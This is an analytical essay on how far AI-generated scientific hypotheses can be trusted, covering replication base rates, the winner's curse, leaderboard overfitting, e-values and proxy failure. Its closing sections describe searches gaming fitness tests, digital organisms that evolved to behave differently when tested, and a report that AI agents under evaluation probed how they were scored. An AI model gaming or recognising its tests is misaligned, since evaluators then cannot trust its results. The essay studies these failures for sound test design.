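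Other evidence also suggests that many of the original claims were wrong. If the effects were real but too small to detect reliably, the failed replications would often come close to statistical significance. Errington and colleagues found that those in the cancer project did not cluster near the threshold. Their spread was consistent with none of the effects being real, although about 60 results are too few to rule out that some were.

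Reversals are harder to explain. When a claimed effect doesn't exist, chance alone produces a significant result in the opposite direction about 2.5% of the time, but in SCORE this happened for about 10% of papers. Some of those effects may run in opposite directions in different settings, or one of the two studies may have had a systematic flaw.

### From replication rates to base rates

The share of original claims that replicate can be very different from the share that are true. If a share *t* of the original claims is true, the share that replicates is *tP* + (1 − *t*)*F*, where *P* and *F* are now the power and false-positive rate of the replications. In the psychology project, where 36% of replications succeeded, a false claim would succeed by chance about 2.5% of the time, since the effect also had to go in the original direction. With a power of 92%, the 36% success rate implies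 that about 37% of the claims were true. But if the real effects were small enough to cut the power to 50%, it implies that about 70% were true.

Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these explanations with a statistical model. They estimated that 67% of the original findings in their sample were true and that the true effects were on average 71% as large as reported. In their data, false positives and exaggerated real effects both contributed to the disappointing results.

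Even a good estimate of *t* gives the probability that a claim is true after it has passed one test and reached a journal, not the base rate. Running the formula backwards would, in principle, give the base rate. If the original studies had a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a *t* of 37% would imply a base rate of about 4%, and a *t* of 70% would imply about 13%.

However, the published record doesn't fit those assumptions. Tyner and colleagues examined every outcome in a sample of 200 papers and estimated that 90% were statistically significant. With 80% power, no more than 80% of results could be significant even if every hypothesis tested were true. Either the studies had much higher power, or many negative results were never reported. Tyner and colleagues attribute the high share to a well-documented bias towards publishing significant results. The Open Science Collaboration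 cites a theoretical analysis in which Ioannidis estimated that such practices probably make more than half of research findings false.

### Whether the rates carry over to AI-generated hypotheses

The replication projects retested findings that had already passed one test, so their results are a better guide to an AI-generated hypothesis after its first successful experiment than before it. They may still underestimate the reliability of a positive result from a laboratory that fixes its analysis in advance and reports every hypothesis it tests, because these practices avoid the selective reporting that distorts the journals.

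AI systems may have a higher base rate of true hypotheses than people, because they can search far more of the literature for evidence against an idea, and Co-Scientist puts its hypotheses through several rounds of criticism before anyone sees them. But they search the same literature that the replication projects tested. If a hypothesis depends on three published findings, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only one in eight.

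Fluent writing can also hide a low base rate. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, mainly in code, reports that generated ideas can look promising but weaken once someone implements them. It also reports that the systems produce plausible results faster than they can show them to be correct. These findings are a reason not to substitute a proposal's quality for a measured hit rate, but they don't establish what the hit rate would be in a biology laboratory.

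One system can also have several base rates. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution tend to propose what scientists already believe, while agents tuned for originality are wrong more often. In its leukaemia work, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) separated drugs that already had some laboratory evidence, such as binimetinib, from completely new suggestions, such as KIRA6. A success rate for the first group is a poor guide to the second. A system could reach a very high hit rate by proposing only what nobody doubts.

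People also change the base rate when they choose which suggestions to test. Experts have some ability to recognise claims that will hold up. In the 2018 study by Camerer and colleagues, researchers' beliefs about which results would replicate were strongly related to the outcomes. In the Brazilian project the relationship was moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between predicted success and the strength of the evidence in the replications. If experts pick three drugs from a long AI-generated list, the hit rate reflects both the system's suggestions and the experts' choices.

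### The liver-fibrosis experiment

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. According to Google DeepMind, he chose two drugs based on his reading of the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. He then tested all five on live human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's choices blocked the scarring and promoted liver cell regeneration, while neither of his helped.

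Gottweis and colleagues, including Peltz, describe in a 2025 paper how the drugs came to be tested. The researchers asked Co-Scientist for hypotheses about which epigenetic changes (changes to the activity of genes that leave their sequence intact) help form the cells that cause the scarring. It suggested three targets, and the researchers used organoids, small pieces of liver tissue grown in the laboratory, to test drugs that act on those targets.

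Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist is better at choosing. If the two were equally good at it, the chance that both working drugs would be among Co-Scientist's three is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%.

The experiment leaves both hit rates very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of suggestions that would pass this test is 9% to 99% for Co-Scientist and 0% to 84% for Peltz. These pass rates include false positives. With a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a pass rate of 9% corresponds to a base rate of about 6%. If the false-positive rate were 10%, even a base rate of zero would fit. Co-Scientist also proposed three leukaemia drugs without expert guidance, one of which worked. Adding these gives three hits in six and an interval of 12% to 88%, but pooling the two sets only makes sense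 if the tasks were equally hard.

The result does count against a very low base rate of good suggestions. If only 1% of Co-Scientist's suggestions were good, at least two of three would pass such a test about one time in a hundred. At 10%, this would happen about one time in 23.

But this reasoning assumes that someone would have reported the experiment whatever its outcome, and Google DeepMind presents it as a positive example. If 20 laboratories each tested three suggestions with a base rate of 10%, there is a 43% chance that at least one would see two or more hits, and that laboratory's result would be the one worth reporting. Without knowing how many similar experiments failed, readers can't tell how much the liver result should raise their estimate.

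Estimating a hit rate usefully takes many more tests. To estimate a pass rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers need to test about 100 suggestions. The base rate is still uncertain by about 13 points, and by more if they don't know the test's error rates precisely. To reliably detect the difference between an AI system whose suggestions pass 40% of the time and an expert whose suggestions pass 20% of the time, they need about 80 suggestions from each. The experts should choose from the same set of possible drugs as the AI system, and the people running the assays shouldn't know who proposed what.

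Google DeepMind is giving independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test its hypotheses in the laboratory. Their results could show how often the hypotheses hold up in experiments, which the liver experiment can't, if the scientists register every hypothesis before testing it and publish the failures along with the successes.

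## Errors from picking the best of many candidates

An AI system can design a thousand enzymes almost as easily as ten. Biologists who test all thousand will usually develop the one that scores best, but because of the *winner's curse*, its score will probably exaggerate how good it is, even if the assay is accurate on average. A separate error, *adaptive overfitting*, occurs when the system uses each test result to decide what to submit next and gradually fits its designs to the quirks of that test.

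### The winner's curse

Suppose the 1,000 enzymes break down an average of 30% of a plastic sample in a day, and their true performance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The assay adds an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 5 points. When independent quantities are added, the squares of their standard deviations add too, so the measurements have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points.

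The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best measurement is therefore about 23 points above average, at 53%. True performance and measurement error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that excess, and the top-scoring enzyme's true performance is only about 41%. If the specification requires 50%, the enzyme appears to meet it, but the chance that it does is less than 1%.

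More generally, let τ be the standard deviation of true quality and σ that of the measurement error. A candidate that measures *x* above average is then on average truly better than average by

*x* · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With equal spreads, the fraction is one half. The table gives the averages for different numbers of candidates, in standard deviations of true quality above the mean.

| Candidates tested | Best measurement | True quality of that candidate |
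|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Testing more candidates improves the winner slowly, and the exaggeration in its measured performance grows just as fast. Measuring each candidate more precisely can be a better use of the laboratory. If biologists measure each of the 1,000 enzymes four times and average the results, the measurement error halves and the winner's true performance rises from 41% to about 44.5%. Measuring 10,000 enzymes once each takes more than twice as many measurements and raises it to only 43.6%.

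The name "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take these estimates at face value should expect the option they choose to be worse than estimated. Even if three options are equally good, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high when the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

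If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the person picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected after finding an error in their simulation. The disappointment shrinks more slowly than first reported as the options move apart, falling to 0.07 at three standard deviations. The curse is therefore worst when the leading candidates are close together, as they often are once a proposer has refined a design many times.

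Selecting only results that pass a threshold exaggerates effects, just as picking the best of many candidates does. If journals publish only statistically significant results and the experiments have a power of 80%, the published effects are on average about 13% too large. At a power of 20%, they are on average more than twice their true size, because only results inflated by chance reach significance. This could explain much of the shrinkage in the replication projects. It can hardly explain an effect that shrinks by 85%, the median in the cancer project, because the original experiment would have to have had a power of only about 6%, barely above its false-positive rate.

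### Correcting the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain and combining it with what people already knew about the options, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. For the enzymes, this means using the formula above and reporting 41% instead of 53%. Biologists can estimate σ by measuring some enzymes twice and comparing the results. The variance of all the measurements is about σ² + τ², so they can then work out τ.

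This correction doesn't depend on how many enzymes they tested, but it does require the average and spread of the whole batch, so someone who sees only the winner's result can't calculate it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods that can estimate the average and spread from the candidates themselves.

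The correction can also be too large. If one design in a thousand works by a new mechanism and really is far better than the rest, a formula based on a bell curve will wrongly discount most of its advantage as luck.

A fresh test avoids that assumption. If biologists measure the winner again, the error in the new result had no influence on their choice, so the new result will be about 41% on average. They should not simply average the two results, because that would give about 47% and bring back half of the exaggeration.

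They might also retest the ten best enzymes and choose the winner of the second round. That enzyme's true performance would be about 43%, two points better. But its second measurement would average 49%, because choosing the best of ten introduces a new winner's curse. They would need one more test, after making the final choice, to get an unbiased figure for it.

### When each result guides the next submission

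Adaptive overfitting is easiest to see in machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers to hidden test questions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

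Each of those lists agrees with the correct answers more often than chance, by about 0.6 percentage points on average. The vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined list would score about 61% on the 4,000 questions by a rough calculation, but only 50% on new ones.

A standard statistical guarantee limits such errors, and the attack shows how it fails. For one list written in advance, the chance that the score on *n* questions differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²*n*). For *k* lists written in advance, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most *k* times that bound. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 lists, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within about 3.6 percentage points of the true accuracy.

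However, the attacker wrote the combined list only after seeing 1,000 pieces of feedback, each showing whether a list scored above 50%. Depending on that feedback, up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different lists could have resulted, and the attacker submits one that fits these particular questions. A guarantee that covers all of them has to multiply the error probability by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of 1,000, which widens the margin from 3.6 points to about 30.

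In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that the same thing happens to researchers who aren't trying to cheat. They cite a simulation by the statistician David Freedman, who generated variables unrelated to the outcome, kept the ones that happened to correlate with it, and fitted a statistical model to them. He found significant relationships where none existed, because he had used the same data to choose the variables and to test them.

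Laboratory assays have some natural protection, because each run brings new random errors. A proposer can overfit only to what stays the same from one run to the next, such as a batch of plastic, a cell line or a simulator. Perhaps one batch contains an additive that certain enzymes attack. After 50 rounds of redesign the proposer will favour those enzymes, and every repeat with the same batch will seem to confirm that they work. A new batch from the same factory would reveal the mistake. (If no plastic from that factory resembles the plastic in a recycling plant, the test itself is the wrong one, as discussed in "When the test measures something other than the goal".)

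### Tests that people can reuse

The simplest remedy is to use fresh test material for every round, but this can be expensive. Dwork and colleagues designed methods that let people reuse a *holdout set*, data set aside for testing, by limiting what they learn from it. In one method, Thresholdout, analysts develop a model on training data and can consult the holdout set only through a program. If the model does about equally well on both sets, the program just confirms this. Otherwise, it returns the model's holdout score with random noise added.

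Analysts who rarely overfit therefore learn very little about the holdout set, and it stays useful. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analysts overfit grows no faster than the square of that size.

A second method, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model reaches a certain accuracy. It works because the answers are mostly predictable. If only 10 out of 1,000 answers are surprising, there are about 2⁷⁸ possible records of the exchange instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. By the same calculation, the margin for the final submission falls from about 30 points to 8.5.

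Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* describes a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Participants therefore don't see small lucky gains and can't build on them. On an ordinary leaderboard under attack, the error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions make it ten times as large. The Ladder's worst-case error bound grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 raises it by about a fifth.

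In return, the Ladder omits most of the feedback and guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Computer scientists have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can accurately answer an unlimited number of adaptively chosen questions, so a remedy has to leave some questions without accurate answers. An AI system that designs enzymes makes slower progress with the Ladder because it can't learn from small improvements that might be real.

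The Ladder also assumes that participants don't share information across accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one participant controls. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a proposer, each with its own account, the test could therefore need 1,000 times as much data. The laboratory should treat all the copies as one participant.

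### Two image benchmarks, rebuilt from scratch

These worst cases may be rare in practice. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. The leading submissions had not overfitted noticeably.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and new classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

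The newest classifiers generally lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. This is evidence against severe adaptive overfitting, which should have caused the largest losses in the newest classifiers because they had benefited from the most tuning. The best classifier on CIFAR-10 dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older type dropped from 93.0% to 84.9%. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking barely changed.

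Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their candidate pool, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had come to a similar view in a smaller study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

This is good evidence that ten years of ordinary reuse did little damage to the ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse can be harmless if researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, because they are then in effect running the Ladder by hand. Their models may also make many of the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chance differences between them to select.

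The evidence applies less well to an AI that optimises directly for a test score and submits thousands of designs a day, because this behaviour is closer to the attack than to the researchers' habits. The study also supports trusting the ranking more than the scores. A laboratory that wants the better of two enzymes could probably trust a reused test, but one that needs an enzyme to meet a fixed specification should test it on fresh material.

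### Choosing among analyses

People and AI systems can also select among analyses of a single dataset. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents data from the same 2017–2018 American health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. The agents could choose which people to include, how to weight them, which other factors to adjust for and how to construct the depression score, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

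The first agent reported that for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D, the depression score was 0.045 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second agent reported practically no difference. Converted to the same units, its estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher.

The two results are more compatible than the agents' conclusions suggest. The first agent's estimate lies just inside the second agent's interval, which is more than twice as wide as the first agent's. The second agent found an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small effect, and a careless reader could mistake that for evidence of no effect. An effect of 0.045 points would hardly matter anyway on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27.

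Still, anyone who saw only one of the reports could not have known how the agent chose its analysis. If each of the four choices had five defensible options, there would be 625 possible analyses. Human researchers could also try many of them, but it would take weeks.

Collecting new data would help, as would fixing the analysis before anyone looks at the data. Repeating the chosen analysis on the same data would not, because it would give the same answer. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim made with agents' help should come with serious attempts to refute it, since agents can run these with little effort too. They also want reviewers to use their own agents to try to refute a submission's main claim. This is more reliable than leaving refutation to the claimant, who could choose which attempts to report. But reanalysing the survey can't show whether vitamin D prevents depression or depressed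 people spend less time in the sun, and Fa and Culjak accept that settling such questions takes experiments.

### E-values and POPPER

Researchers often want to keep testing until the evidence is clear, but with ordinary statistics this raises the false-positive rate. If they collect data in five equal batches, test at the 5% level after each, and stop at the first significant result, a wrong hypothesis passes about 14% of the time.

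An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that allows this kind of stopping. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the *null hypothesis* (the claim that there is no effect) is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the null is true. The average payout is then at most one dollar, so the chance of a payout of 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20.

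Multiplying e-values corresponds to starting with one dollar and betting the whole payout from each test on the next. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet multiplies the money by at most 1 on average, whatever happened before, so the average after any number of tests is at most one dollar. No rule for deciding when to stop can raise the average above that. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α therefore has a false-positive rate of at most α, even if they decide after each result whether to continue and what to test next.

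*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system built on this principle. One language-model agent derives a testable consequence of a hypothesis, another runs the statistical test, and a third component rejects tests that are not relevant enough. The system converts each *p*-value (the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no effect) into an e-value. The paper's example fits the formula *e* = 1/(2√*p*).

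In that example, the hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. A test for interactions between proteins gave a *p*-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. A test for correlated gene activity gave a *p*-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third test produced no *p*-value, though the reported totals imply that it halved the product. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, raised the product to 30.78, above the 10 required for a false-positive rate of 10%.

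The conversion makes the test stricter, because a single test would need a *p*-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10 by itself, whereas an ordinary test at the same rate needs only 0.1 or less.

Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false-positive rate on datasets whose columns they had randomly shuffled to remove real relationships. With a target of 10%, the rates on three benchmarks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and its statistical power was around 60%. A version that combined *p*-values by a conventional method had false-positive rates of 17% to 31%.

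The mathematical guarantee holds only if the null hypothesis in each test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Without the relevance check, the false-positive rate exceeded 30% on one benchmark and reached 30% on another. With a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 78% on one of them. Even the correlation test in the ZAP70 example is doubtful, because two genes can be active in the same immune cells without either one regulating the other. Shuffled data contain few such correlations, so the measured rates are probably lower than the rates in real use.

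The agent also has to choose each test without knowing what the data contain. POPPER shows it only the column names and descriptions. But the biological databases are public, and the language model may have learned about their contents from published papers.

POPPER has only analysed existing databases. Huang and colleagues say that it could also direct laboratory experiments, and the e-value mathematics would work just as well there, but Fa and Culjak point out that nobody has yet used it that way. POPPER can show that a hypothesis fits existing data, which helps researchers decide which enzyme or drug to test first, but it can't replace the test.

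Huang and colleagues also warn that a low false-positive rate doesn't ensure that discoveries are true, because that also depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 1,000 hypotheses at 10%, POPPER would have to require a product of 10,000 for each hypothesis instead of 10. Methods that limit only the average share of false discoveries are less strict.

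### Registering hypotheses before testing them

All these corrections depend on knowing what else people tested. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a public registry in which AI systems would have to record every hypothesis before testing it in a simulation or automated laboratory. Such preregistration is mandatory for clinical trials but less common elsewhere, partly because it takes researchers' time. An automated system could do it with a single software call, so skipping it would have to be deliberate.

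A registry would be especially useful because different AI systems tend to suggest similar hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to suggest hypotheses that extend published papers. For materials science papers, suggestions from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72 for repeated suggestions from one model. Ten suggestions from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and using ten different models raised this to only 3.6.

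Many laboratories may test the same wrong hypothesis without knowing about each other. If one of them gets a positive result by chance, a registry would let it see how many others had tested the hypothesis.

Each registry entry would need to include the analysis plan and the results as well as the hypothesis. Without the plan, both vitamin D agents could have registered their hypotheses honestly and still chosen a convenient analysis afterwards. If the results were missing, a company could register 10,000 hypotheses and publish only the success, and readers would lack the average and spread of all the results, which they need to correct the published one.

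Registration is most convincing when the data don't exist yet, because a time stamp can show that a company registered its prediction before the laboratory ran the assay. With a public health survey or a simulation, someone could have privately analysed the data or run the simulation before registering, and the time stamp wouldn't reveal it. Registration also doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting. A proposer who openly registers each new design after seeing the last result can still fit the designs to one batch of plastic, so the final design needs a test on a new batch.

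Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that agreement and compliance will be difficult to get. Companies will not want competitors to see their drug candidates, and some hypotheses about pathogens would be dangerous to publish. As a partial solution to both problems, a company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry, which reveals nothing about its content, and disclose the entry itself later or only to an auditor. Funders, journals and regulators could then refuse to rely on an AI-generated result without a matching entry, as long as someone also checks that the unsuccessful entries have results.

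## When the test measures something other than the goal

Suppose a recycling company wants an enzyme that breaks down used plastic bottles despite their dyes, labels and food remains. The laboratory tests each enzyme on clean plastic film, because film gives more consistent results. Breakdown of the film is a *proxy*, a quantity that people measure in place of the outcome they care about.

A measurement of a proxy contains two kinds of error:

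*measurement* = *goal* + *gap* + *noise*

If an enzyme breaks down 50% of the test film in a day but only 20% of the company's waste, the test overstates its performance on the waste by 30 percentage points. If the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 5 points, averaging *n* runs reduces it to 5/√*n*, which is half a point after 100 runs. Averaging doesn't reduce the 30-point gap, which can't be detected from the film results alone.

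A gap between the test and the goal can also cause a winner's curse that repetition doesn't remove. Suppose the assay in the earlier 1,000-enzyme example has no noise, but each enzyme's result on film differs from its result on waste by a fixed amount. Across enzymes, this difference averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring enzyme would again score 53%, now on film, but achieve only about 41% on waste, however often biologists repeated the assay.

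### Why optimization makes a proxy worse

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of Goodhart effect, in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse.

The *regressional* kind is the winner's curse. It affects every imperfect proxy, but a higher score usually still means a better candidate.

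That no longer holds in the *extremal* kind, where the search reaches candidates very different from those in which people first saw the relationship. Suppose that an enzyme that binds plastic with strength *x* breaks it down at a rate of *x* − *x*²/20, because an enzyme that binds too tightly can't move on to the next piece. In a first batch with strengths from 1 to 4, the rates rise from 0.95 to 3.2 in almost a straight line, so binding strength looks like an excellent proxy. An AI system that keeps increasing binding strength will reach the best possible rate, 5, at a strength of 10, but the rate then falls, reaching zero at a strength of 20. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning.

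In the *causal* kind, someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. The *adversarial* kind involves another agent with different aims. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator scores candidates by *G* + *X*, where *G* is the regulator's goal and *X* is irrelevant to it. An agent who knows this can favour candidates in which a high *X* goes together with something the agent wants. The highest-scoring candidates tend to have a high *X*, so by picking them the regulator unknowingly serves the agent's aims.

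The damage this does depends on how hard someone optimizes. Ten hand-made enzymes are unlikely to include one with a binding strength of 20, but a search through ten million designs may well find one. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the discrepancy between proxy and goal takes extreme values. Laboratories rarely know this frequency in advance, because extreme discrepancies seldom turn up in a small first batch.

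### Heart drugs that improved the measurement

Clinical trials often rely on proxies, which doctors call *surrogate endpoints*. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, explain that trials of outcomes such as death or loss of vision often need many participants and years of follow-up. Trials that measure tumour size, cholesterol or blood pressure instead are quicker and cheaper.

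A surrogate can correlate with the outcome and still be a poor test of a drug. Grey hair predicts death, for example, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. Ideally, the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect on the outcome, so that patients with the same surrogate value do equally well whether or not they took the drug. This isn't the case if the drug changes the surrogate without affecting the disease, or if it also harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't reflect.

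The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal irregular rhythm. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to prevent sudden deaths. CAST included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked in all of them by the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats. It randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

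After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients taking them died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and could not explain how the drugs had caused the deaths. They later also stopped a trial of a third drug because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

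More heart recordings would only have confirmed that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The trial revealed the harm because it compared deaths on the drugs with deaths on placebo.

Pelacarsen seemed to have a better surrogate. The drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level in the blood is largely inherited. In a press release, Ionis (2022), which developed the drug, called the particle a causal risk factor for cardiovascular disease. In an earlier trial, the dose Novartis later chose for its large trial brought 98% of participants below the recommended risk threshold.

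Novartis tested pelacarsen against a placebo in more than 8,000 people with cardiovascular disease. In September 2026, it announced that the drug had lowered lipoprotein(a) but had not reduced cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, as reported in Bloomberg's *Novartis Drug Fails Key Test for New Heart Disease Approach*.

This doesn't prove that lipoprotein(a) is a bad surrogate. Lowering it may help only with a different drug, a larger reduction or an earlier start. Also, 35.1% of patients on pelacarsen and 18.3% of those on placebo stopped treatment early, according to BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026). If the drug had cut the risk by 20% in patients who kept taking it and done nothing for those who stopped, the overall reduction would have been about 13%, which is harder to detect.

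The result is still substantial evidence against the surrogate. BioSpace reports that analysts at Leerink Partners cut their estimate of a competing lipoprotein(a) drug's chance of success from 50% to 20%. They kept it above zero because that drug works differently and lowers lipoprotein(a) further.

An AI system asked for a molecule that lowers lipoprotein(a) would have succeeded completely with pelacarsen.

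### Searches that found loopholes

Nobody was trying to exploit the surrogate in either drug trial, but an automated search can exploit a test without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples of this from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm makes many copies of a program or design, changes them at random, keeps those that score best on a *fitness function*, and repeats.

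In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop control software for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The fitness function rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot, and the algorithm almost immediately produced software with nearly perfect scores. The software was applying forces that would have been disastrous on a real carrier, but they were so large that the number no longer fitted into the simulator's memory and rolled over to zero.

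In another project, researchers used an algorithm to repair a faulty sorting program and tested the repairs by checking whether the numbers returned were in order. The algorithm produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Physicists searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at the same point. After they corrected their model, the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law.

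Designs can exploit loopholes in tests on real equipment too. One evolved circuit, discussed in "Designs with and without a testable explanation", worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on quirks of one particular chip.

In the most worrying example, digital organisms evolved to behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria was studying these organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population rose anyway. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

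Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests. One that performs them 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of passing all ten, though its copying also speeds up much less. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

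The collection can't show how common such loopholes are, because Lehman and colleagues chose the best stories from 90 submissions. But they think the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during a test, as Ofria's organisms had evolved to do. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

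According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These readings closely matched the official test procedure. For a car without such software, laboratory emissions may be a reasonable proxy for emissions on the road. The software broke that relationship, and repeating the official test would have given the same clean result each time.

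### What each failure needed

A surrogate that failed to predict the outcome was enough to make the drug trials misleading. The aircraft software scored well because the simulator was flawed and the search tried enough candidates to find the flaw. Neither the algorithm nor the software had any concept of cheating. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, came from people who knew the test and wanted to pass it without meeting the standard.

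Ofria's organisms show that an artifact can behave differently during a test even if nobody intended it to. Testers who find such behaviour in AI-written software therefore can't conclude that the proposer meant to deceive them. An AI system with information about an assay can also design an enzyme that works only at the acidity the assay uses.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) also covered this finding.

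### Which remedies work

| Remedy | Poor proxy | Blind search | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same test | No | No | No |
| Measuring the final outcome | Yes | Yes, if done outside the simulator | Only if the artifact can't recognise the measurement |
| Varied and undisclosed tests | Not if they share the proxy | Often | Often, until the proposer can predict them |
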